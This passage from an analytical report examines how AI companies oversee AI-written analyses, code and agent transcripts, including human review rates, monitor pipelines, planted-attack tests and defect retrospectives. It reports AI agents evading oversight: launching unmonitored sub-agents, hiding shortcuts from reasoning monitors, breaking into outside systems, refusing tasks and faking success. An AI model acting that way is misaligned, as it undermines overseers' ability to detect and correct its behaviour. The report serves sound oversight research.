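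The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. So companies can't assume that a model that carries out tasks well also judges proposals well.

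The human figure is uncertain as well. Often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues estimated the figure by combining scores from different researchers. On the 50 pairs where one researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. These were also relatively clear cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%, so human review of research ideas isn't a very reliable standard either. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both the researchers and the model might do better with more time.

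AI does better when it can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed research problem. The model designs experiments and decides what to try next, while a separate agent writes the code. Across eight tasks, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Anthropic reports a similar advantage in a different test. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models for a better next step. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, and another Claude model judged the answers, so the result doesn't show that Claude generally has better judgement than researchers.

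The two kinds of result are compatible, because an agent that designs a poor experiment in TasteVal sees the result and can try again, while a reviewer who rejects a good proposal usually never finds out that it was good. Companies therefore have a better case for letting AI choose the next step within an approved project than for letting it decide which proposals people see. If they use AI to filter proposals, researchers should read a random sample of the rejected ones.

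## How much human attention do experiment analyses and agent logs get?

AI companies have published far less about who checks their experiment analyses than about who approves their code. No leading company appears to report what share of AI-written analyses a person has examined. Anthropic and OpenAI have given some figures for their internal agents' logs, which allow a rough estimate of how many logs are read by a person.

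### Why analyses are harder to track than code

An analysis, unlike a pull request, doesn't need approval before people act on it. For example, when an agent posts a chart in a team's chat and a researcher looks at it and starts the next experiment, the company has no event to record as either a review or a skipped review.

Analyses also lack an agreed unit. An analysis could be one chart, a file of code with its results, or a finished report, and agents can easily try many versions. If an agent makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks like an improvement (1 − 0.95²⁰). A reviewer who receives only a chart of that comparison can't tell that the agent made 19 others. A company could count the conclusions that people acted on and keep a record of the discarded attempts with each one.

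Errors in analyses can also take much longer to surface. Users complain about a broken export button the same day, but a wrong conclusion about a training method may be discovered only when a larger model performs worse than expected, after other teams have relied on that conclusion. Even simple omissions can go unnoticed for days. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, Claude agents refused parts of a task, and their operators found out only through a manual review three days later, according to Webull.

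### What a reviewer would check

In the first section's example, an agent compared two training methods over 40 runs. Suppose all 20 runs of method A finished, with an average score of 70, but only 12 of method B's 20 runs finished, with an average of 74. The agent left out the 8 runs that crashed and concluded that B is better.

Rerunning the agent's code is the easiest check to automate. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. But in this example, a rerun would produce 74 again, because the code does what the agent wrote it to do.

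Checking the data would reveal the problem, because the reviewer would compare the runs that the team launched with the runs in the chart and find eight missing. To test the conclusion, she then has to find out what caused the crashes. If method B caused them, and the last saved versions of the crashed models scored 50, B's average over all 20 runs is 64.4 and A wins. If a faulty machine caused them, the agent was right to leave those runs out, but it should have reported that it did. This judgement requires knowledge of the experiment, so it is a better use of a researcher's time than the rerun.

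### Drawing a random sample

To draw a random sample, a company first needs a list of analyses. Experiment-tracking software could add an entry whenever an agent saves a result, and teams could add the conclusions they cite when they make a decision. The company should choose the sample after the work is finished, so that neither the agent nor the researcher can predict which analyses reviewers will check. Reviewers should get the raw data and write their own conclusion before they read the agent's.

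It makes sense to check important analyses more often, but the company then has to correct for this when it estimates the overall error rate. Suppose agents finish 1,000 analyses in a month, of which 50 feed into major decisions. Reviewers check 25 of those 50 and 25 of the other 950, and find serious errors in five of the first group and one of the second. The estimate is then about 10 faulty analyses among the 50 and 38 among the 950, or 4.8% overall. Dividing six errors by 50 reviews would give 12%, which is far too high. The estimate of 38 is very uncertain because it comes from a single error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to about 185.

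### Logs of training runs

When an agent watches a training run, its log covers only what it noticed. A reviewer who checks each restart and dismissed warning can judge those decisions but won't find warning signs the agent overlooked. To find those, she needs records the agent didn't write, such as the training software's measurements, and should examine some periods when the agent reported nothing.

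Some training errors cause no visible trouble. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of a model's written reasoning to the reward function, the program that scores a model's behaviour during training. Companies try to avoid this because a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed.

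Sometimes a company decides reviewing a sample isn't enough. In August 2026, after several security incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that most of this training had resumed by the end of the month, but some environments would stay paused until people had reviewed them.

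### Fifty transcripts a week

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it monitors its internal agents, alongside an index of AI-led work. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that software screened every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines transcripts afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the number of transcripts it flags each week, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&amp;D work* gives the rate.

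| Stage | Who or what examines the work | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before an action takes effect | Online monitor (software) | Every action, and more than 1 billion decisions in August |
| After the action | Offline monitor (software) | About 100,000 transcripts flagged a week, or 1 to 2 in every 1,000 |
| Review of the flagged transcripts | More software | About 100,000 a week |
| Escalation | People | About 50 cases a week |

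People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts (50 ÷ 100,000). If 100,000 flags are one to two in every thousand transcripts, the total is 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people see one in 1 to 2 million:

**Human share = 50 ÷ (50 to 100 million) = 0.00005% to 0.0001%**

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, get the same result.

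The calculation assumes that the flag rate and the weekly counts refer to the same set of transcripts, which may not be true. If 30,000 agents work around the clock, they work about 300 million minutes a week, so 50 to 100 million transcripts would average only three to six minutes each, which is short for agents that can work for hours. The offline monitor may cover more than these 30,000 agents, or many transcripts may be fragments of longer tasks. But even if the calculation understates the human share a hundredfold, people see no more than one transcript in 10,000.

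The calculation also leaves out engineers who read their own agents' output as they work, because it measures only how much the monitoring system sends to a person. Anthropic's 100% means only that software examined each action. A company should publish separate figures for the share monitored by software and the share read by a person, because a reader who sees only "100% monitored" could easily assume that people do much of the monitoring.

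In figures from earlier in 2026, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and escalated about 1,000 conversations to people, according to IT Brief UK. That is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, a much larger share than at Anthropic, but it amounts to about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50. Many of OpenAI's cases came from employees who were deliberately testing the system. The shares differ mainly because the companies counted different numbers of transcripts, so they are weak evidence of which company devotes more human attention to them.

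### Estimating what the filters miss

Having people review only a tiny share of transcripts could be reasonable, because most presumably show agents doing ordinary work and reading millions of them would waste people's time. The important figure is how many harmful cases the software discards before a person sees them, which nobody can work out from the number of flags.

One way to estimate it is for people to read a random sample of all transcripts as well as the cases the software selects. Suppose they read 300 random transcripts a week, six times as many as Anthropic's reviewers see now, and find no problems. They can then conclude, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of transcripts have a problem they would recognise. With 50 million transcripts a week, that could still mean nearly 500,000 transcripts with problems. As with comprehension audits, a random sample of everything is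 unlikely to catch rare problems.

The 300 readings would be more informative if they came from the flagged transcripts that the later filters had discarded. If three of the 300 were serious, the filters would be discarding about 1,000 serious cases a week (95% confidence interval roughly 340 to 2,900) while passing on only 50 cases. The company would then know that its filters were too strict. It would still need to read some unflagged transcripts, because the first monitor can miss serious cases too.

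For rare problems, the company can plant cases. Anthropic and OpenAI already test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to show the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports only how often its monitors flag these transcripts, not how many then pass the later filters and reach a person. If the monitors flagged 90% of planted attacks, the filters passed on 60% of those, and reviewers recognised 80% of what they received, the whole system would catch only 43% (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8).

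GovAI therefore recommends that companies report the share of planted attacks that reach human reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also warns that the results mean little unless the planted attacks resemble real ones. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may notice only the obvious cases.

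Companies have also tested the later stages least. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarisation and human-review steps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic sometimes updates its filters without checking the effect on recall, the share of harmful cases that the system catches. If so, test results from before an update may no longer apply to the system in use.

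Pistillo and colleagues propose hiding flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both software and people. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The results would probably be too favourable, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

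Speed matters as well, because an agent can keep working while its transcript awaits review. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At Anthropic, human review almost always happens within a week. If an incident produced 5,000 cases that needed human review, reviewers who handled 50 a week would need almost two years. They would surely work faster in an emergency, but no company has shown how much faster.

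### Transcripts that nobody had read

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had missed these cases even though it had stored the transcripts. It began reviewing them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office.

In its first search, Anthropic used AI agents to check about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. But the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Staff discovered these in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a two-stage sweep covered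 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review.

The first search missed the fourth incident because it didn't include the relevant transcripts. A better monitor reading the same 141,000 transcripts would have missed it too, so coverage needs to be tested separately from the monitor's accuracy. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use, which implies that some forms are still not covered.

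A recording system can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, from May 2025 to April 2026, disabled both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged ones on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. The setting applied to conversations with people rather than agents' work, but the same mistake could affect any monitoring system. A company could look for such gaps by regularly sending a harmless, marked test case through every platform and checking that it reaches a reviewer.

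Logs are still valuable when they exist and somebody reads them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. This is mildly reassuring at best, because an agent that had erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in the list. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an OpenAI report from October 2026 on agents that launched other agents with monitoring switched off.

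### What written reasoning can leave out

Many monitors read an agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as well as its actions. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that a fairly simple monitor based on GPT-4o was very effective at catching reward hacking when it could read another model's reasoning, because that model often wrote down its plan to cheat. The paper did not determine whether the written reasoning included everything important behind the model's behaviour.

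A model's written reasoning can give a misleading picture of its behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that during a training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was becoming harder to monitor. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise models for what they write in their reasoning.

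The technical error that Redwood Research describes created this kind of risk for three Claude models, though the exposure alone doesn't show that they learned to conceal anything. Reviewers should therefore find out whether training put pressure on a model's reasoning before they rely on it.

However, according to Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the Google model of that name gets worse at hard tasks when it defeats monitoring of its reasoning, though it can often do so when it has a motive. If that holds for other models, their reasoning should be more trustworthy when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. But many harmful actions, such as deleting a file or dropping inconvenient results, are easy, so the reasoning behind them may not be more trustworthy.

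A log can omit important information even when the agent isn't concealing anything. The agent that dropped eight crashed runs may never have considered whether they were relevant. If so, its reasoning would contain nothing about them, and the reviewer would have to find them in the list of runs the team launched.

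## Do later defects show whether the review was good enough?

Suppose a reviewer misses the eight crashed runs and another team discovers the mistake months later. If the company recorded how closely the reviewer checked the analysis, it could learn which kinds of review let such mistakes through.

Chan and colleagues call this an oversight effectiveness retrospective. The company takes a random subset of its AI-generated outputs and keeps a record of each:

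| What the company records | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether a person reviewed it, and how | One colleague read the analysis script line by line |
| How much AI helped with the review | An AI reviewer left two comments |
| Any defects | The script drops runs that crashed |
| How serious they are | High, because a team chose a training method on this basis |
| When someone found them | 70 days after the review |

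The retrospective then reports the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find, grouped by severity and level of oversight. Anthropic's retrospective test of its AI reviewer on old changes was narrower, covering only the bugs behind known incidents.

Chan and colleagues rank this measure as needing the most effort of those they suggest for tracking oversight. Someone has to decide what counts as a defect, which is harder for a scientific analysis than for a program that crashes. The company also has to trace each defect back to an output, its review and the parts that AI wrote. It may hesitate to publish the results because they could expose weak oversight.

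The total defect rate is a poor measure of review, because a thorough reviewer finds more defects and so raises it. A company should separately count escaped defects, which someone finds only after the output has passed review:

**Escaped-defect rate = outputs found faulty after review ÷ all reviewed outputs**

### Three reasons for a rising rate

Chan and colleagues suggest that more frequent defects would point to a wider oversight gap. That is often right, but the rate can also rise because the company has become better at finding defects. Suppose a company finds 20 escaped defects per 1,000 changes in spring and 30 in summer. At least three different causes could produce those numbers:

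| | Faulty changes | Caught in review | Escaped | Found later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spring | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Summer, if agents made more errors | 150 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Summer, if review became weaker | 100 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Summer, if later detection improved | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30 |

The gap widened if agents made more errors or review became weaker. If later detection improved, the same number of defects escaped as before, but the company knows about more of them. The number caught in review helps to identify the cause, since it rises to 90 when agents make more errors, falls to 40 when review weakens and stays at 60 when only later detection improves. In practice, several of these may change at once.

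Defect counts can change greatly when the detection method changes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used automated rules to look for security flaws in public code. An early version of one rule flagged ordinary import statements as a flaw, which inflated the count about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. If existing checks catch human errors more reliably than AI errors, they will make AI's work look better than it is.

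### Recent work has had less time to fail

Defects in a change merged last week have had only a week to surface. If a third of escaped defects surface within a month and the rest within six months, a batch with 30 escaped defects will show only 10 after a month. A company that compared this batch with an equally defective one from six months earlier would see a false improvement of two-thirds. The average time to discovery would also look shorter for the recent batch, because the defects that take longer to surface haven't been found yet.

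*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compares 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, tracing later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the faulty code. The researchers divided each project's period of agent use into four quarters and found that the share of agents' pull requests that introduced bugs fell between the second quarter and the third. They suggest that agents improved and that developers learned to check the agents' work, but part of the drop may have occurred because the later pull requests had less time to reveal their bugs. The comparison with people is less affected by this difference in time because the researchers drew equal numbers of both from each quarter. Agents' pull requests introduced bugs slightly less often in every quarter, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last, where it was still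 tiny.

The usual remedy is to give every change the same follow-up period, such as 90 days, and to leave out changes that are too recent. But some defects take longer to appear. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a faulty fix that Microsoft shipped in July 2026, which was on its servers for more than three months before it contributed to the outage of 13 November. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, but a defect in AI-written code could go unnoticed just as long, and a 90-day count would miss it. A company should therefore report how many defects people had found after 30, 90 and 180 days, and update the older figures as new defects appear.

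### When deeper review looks worse

Even with perfect records, a company can draw the wrong conclusion if it reviews its riskiest work most closely. Suppose it merges 1,000 AI-written changes, gives the 200 risky ones a deep review and only glances at the other 800:

| | Risky changes, deep review | Routine changes, a glance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changes | 200 | 800 |
| Faulty | 20 | 16 |
| Caught in review | 16 | 4 |
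| Escaped | 4 | 12 |
| Escaped-defect rate | 2% | 1.5% |
| Share of faults caught | 80% | 25% |

Deep review catches 80% of faults and a glance catches 25%, yet deep review has the higher escaped-defect rate. This is only because it was used on the risky changes, a tenth of which were faulty to begin with, compared with one in fifty of the routine ones. A manager who judged by the escaped-defect rate might conclude that deep review is worse than a glance. Hospital death rates can mislead in the same way, because more patients die in intensive care than on ordinary wards, but they were sicker to begin with.

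The comparison changes within each class, where deep review gives a lower defect rate than a glance. If a glance caught 25% of the faults in risky changes too, 15 of the 20 would escape, for a rate of 7.5% instead of 2%. If deep review caught 80% of the faults in routine changes, about 3 of the 16 would escape, for a rate of 0.4% instead of 1.5%.

### Finding out how much a review catches

**Comparison within risk classes** requires each class to include both lightly and closely reviewed changes. Most companies have a few such exceptions to their usual practice, because engineers sometimes skim a risky change when they are busy or study a routine one out of curiosity. But they may have picked changes that looked especially safe or suspicious, so the comparison can still mislead.

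**Random assignment** solves this. After sorting changes by risk, the company randomly chooses which ones get a deeper review. Giving risky changes only a glance would be reckless, but the company could safely give some routine changes a deep review and some risky ones a second reviewer. The main difficulty is that escaped defects are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.5% and 0.4% at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 1,200 routine changes with each kind of review, which is three times the number of routine changes in the example.

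**Expert re-review** gives an answer sooner than waiting for users to complain. Experts check a random sample without seeing the first verdict, as with AI-approved changes. If they re-read 200 of the 800 routine changes and found 3 faulty ones, the estimate for all 800 would be 12, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 35. Recent changes get the same scrutiny as old ones, so rates from different months are easier to compare. However, experts may miss the same faults as the first reviewer.

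**Planted errors** have the advantage that the company knows how many there are. It adds harmless mistakes to some changes, counts how many the reviewers catch, and makes sure that someone removes the rest before the merge. If reviewers catch a share r of the planted errors, and r is about the same for real ones, the company can estimate how many real defects escaped:

**Escaped defects ≈ real defects caught in review × (1 − r) ÷ r**

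In the example, people who glanced at the routine changes caught 4 real defects. If they also caught 10 of 40 planted errors, r is 25% and the estimate is 4 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 12, which is the true number. With only 40 planted errors, r could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%, so the estimate could be as low as 6 or as high as 24. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

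Chan and colleagues also propose controlled tests of whether oversight would catch an AI system that had been told to sabotage the work.

### Half a million functions that nobody reviewed

The evidence on defects in AI-written code mostly comes from outside the leading AI companies, and much of it concerns the code rather than the review. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, carried out one of the largest comparisons. They collected 507,044 functions that people had written for public projects, 285,249 in Python and 221,795 in Java. They then gave three AI models the description of each function and had them write their own versions. Static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, searched all the versions for defects and security vulnerabilities. This is the share of functions with at least one:

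| Author | Python: defect | Python: vulnerability | Java: defect | Java: vulnerability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 55.5% | 5.6% | 34.3% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 38.7% | 8.0% | 35.3% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 8.0% | 69.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 5.7% | 27.2% | 6.1% |

The results for defects are mixed, and many of the "defects" are minor. About 47% of those in human-written Python came from breaking a single rule against using parts of a program that its author had marked as internal. Experienced developers often break this rule on purpose. The security results are more consistent. Every model produced vulnerable functions more often than people did in both languages. The AI versions were also much shorter on average, so the difference per line of code was even larger.

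Chan and colleagues cite this study as a reason to think that AI may be more error-prone than people. The study is weak evidence about AI systems in late 2026, because the ChatGPT versions came from an April 2023 model and all three models wrote isolated functions without seeing the rest of the project or running tests. The comparison was also uneven, because people may have reviewed and corrected the human-written functions over the years, while the AI versions were first drafts. The study therefore gives some indication of how much review such drafts needed, but not of how many defects reviewers would have missed.

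### What happened to agents' code after the merge

Newer studies follow code that developers accepted, and agents do better in them. Kraishan sampled pull requests that agents and people had opened in popular public projects between December 2024 and July 2025, and tracked the merged ones for 90 days. He counted how often a later commit message indicated that somebody had reverted, or undone, a change. The rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin, an agent from Cognition. Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot were all between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

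These rates do not show that Codex writes better code than people. Developers choose which tasks to give to which agent, and Codex may have received easier ones. Some of the reverts may also have undone a different change, because Kraishan searched all later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most.

He found possible security flaws in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, the reverse of what Cotroneo and colleagues found. The agents he studied were newer and worked inside real projects. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request was several times larger than anyone else's and so had more code that could contain a flaw. Size can also distort comparisons between agents. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 bug fixes by agents and found that most of the differences between agents disappeared after adjusting for how much code each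 had changed.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) covers agents that save their work directly to a project. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's commits in the same projects. For Aider, another coding tool, the rates were 0.17% for the tool and 0.90% for people. Developers reverted OpenHands' commits slightly more often than people's, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%.

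The same study looked at who had last changed each file before a person fixed a bug in it. AI was the last author less often than its share of all commits would predict, and Claude Code was the last author only a third as often as predicted. The researchers treat this as evidence that AI does not introduce more defects than people do. But they counted only fixes by people, and 55% of Claude Code's commits mentioned fixing bugs. If agents usually repair their own mistakes, this method would miss many of those mistakes.

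Agents also correct errors before anyone else can see them. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined session transcripts from a codebase that Claude wrote entirely. In 15 of the 105 cases in which Claude generated code, it introduced an error and fixed it before saving a commit. Eight of these errors were in the tests, four were in the program itself, and in the other three Claude had failed to update the tests after a correct change. Studies that start from commits would miss all 15. That is reasonable for measuring what reached the reviewer, but a company's defect rate will depend on the stage at which it starts counting errors.

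*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, 2026) shows how a company could measure time to discovery more systematically. Liu ran static analysis before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits to attribute each new issue to a specific commit, then checked whether the issue remained in the latest version of the project. For each of five AI assistants, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue. A company could add the level of review to such records and see which kinds of issue survive a deep review.

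### A company that reviewed less and saw no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a real retrospective. It uses a mid-sized software company's internal records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests. Over that time, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

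The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after merging an AI-written change. If human review had been catching many serious defects, one might instead expect more of them to escape.

One explanation is that AI reviewers caught what people no longer did. It is also possible that much of the lost human review had been superficial, or that the company stopped human review mainly for its safest changes. He and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and they warn that their measures are crude. Reverts and quick fixes do not capture every defect or incident, or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. Rapid growth in the number of changes also lowers the share that are reverts. If this month's reverts mostly undo last month's changes, and the number of changes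 has doubled since then, the share will be about half what it would have been without that growth. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

### Surveys of production failures

Surveys of managers have found much worse results. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) surveyed 200 technology managers in the United States, all at organisations that use AI for software development. Of these managers, 94% rated AI-generated code as higher in quality than human-written code when they reviewed it. Yet 78% said production incidents had increased over the past year, 86% said senior staff spent more time fixing code, and 82% reported at least one production problem with AI-generated code in the past six months. Sixty-two percent said their teams often or always ship such code without checking it line by line.

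New Relic, which sells software for monitoring programs in production, concludes from its survey that companies need more of this monitoring. The survey does not establish that weak review caused the incidents. New Relic reports its figures as shares of the whole sample, so they do not show whether the organisations that skip line-by-line checks have more incidents. Many respondents also said they now release software more often, and a company that doubles its releases can have more incidents even if each release is safer than before.

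New Relic's report also states that AI-generated code introduces roughly 1.7 times more critical runtime issues. For this figure it links to a report by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, rather than using its own survey. The title of CodeRabbit's announcement, which Agarwal and colleagues list among their sources, mentions only "issues", not critical or runtime ones. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* then attributed the figure to New Relic's own study. A reader could easily mistake this for two independent findings, but both come from CodeRabbit.

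A second survey has similar limits. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *AI code causes real world production outages* that the debugging company Undo surveyed 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. 81% said that their organisation had had a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. Large companies merge so many changes that this figure could be high even if very few changes caused incidents. For example, if each company merged 1,000 AI-written changes in six months and each change had a 1 in 600 chance of causing an incident, about 81% of the companies would have at least one. Judging the quality of review would require the number of incidents per change for both AI-written and human-written code.

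Collections of failures have no such denominator either, but they show what to look for. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) gathered 547 confirmed failures of coding agents from public bug reports. The most serious happened during ordinary tasks rather than attacks, and one cause was that agents prioritized appearing successful over doing the job correctly. A reviewer who relies on an agent's summary of its work would be unlikely to catch that.

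People may disagree about whether AI caused a failure. IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* (2026) describes a series of outages at Amazon. According to the Financial Times, an internal briefing note listed the use of generative AI among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that only one of the outages was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. Both accounts could be true, since an AI tool can contribute to an outage by giving an engineer bad advice. A retrospective that counted only defects in AI-written code would miss such a case.

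## What do AI companies publish about oversight, and who can check it?

Review logs, agent transcripts and defect records mostly stay inside the companies that collect them, so outsiders depend on what each company chooses to publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released figures on how they use AI in their own research. These figures mainly measure how much work the AI does and include little information about how closely people check that work.

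### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI R&D Claude performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Its oversight figures cover agent monitoring, in which software examined every action and about 50 cases a week reached a person. To measure Claude's share of the work, Anthropic built an index on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends.

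Epoch AI had divided AI R&D into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI drew up the list from existing research and brainstorming, and presents it as a first attempt. In Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, the levels run from AL0 to AL5:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
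| AL1–AL2 | Assists to a lesser degree than at AL3 | Most of the work |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of the task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic applied the scale. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude grader assigned the automation level.

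By August, Claude led 26% of the measured work (AL4), up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "collaborates" on about 90% of staff's work, but that figure includes the 26% that Claude leads.

The definition of the "leads" level requires a person to supervise, but not to read the output, repeat an experiment or understand the method. An engineer could supervise a task at AL4 by spending a day checking Claude's work or by glancing at a summary.

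A task can move up the scale because people pay less attention to it. Suppose a researcher used to give Claude a step-by-step plan and check each step, but now writes one sentence and looks only at the final chart. The task moves from AL3 to AL4 even if the model is the same. Better models probably explain most of the rise to 26%, since researchers could hardly have delegated this much to a model that kept failing. But the rise also means that people have stopped closely directing about a quarter of the measured work, and the index doesn't show what kind of supervision replaced that direction.

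Claude also helped produce its own rating. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. The rating could understate or overstate the human's contribution. A Slack message such as "Claude fixed it" may leave out an hour of human steering, and a researcher may present Claude's idea as her own. Anthropic could test the grader by choosing tasks at random and asking the people who did them to rate them without seeing Claude's rating.

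### OpenAI's success and intervention rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports the outcomes of individual tasks. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them between January and July. Over the most recent six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

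The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is reasonable for measuring success, but those tasks may be the ones that most need oversight, and they may include many analyses of experiments.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents' success rates were 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

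OpenAI warns that some of the increase may come from changes in the work that researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For example, if agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% even though the agents have not improved at either kind of task.

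OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These answers suggest that people were still setting the direction, but they don't show whether researchers read the code used to test the ideas.

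### Why people might intervene less often

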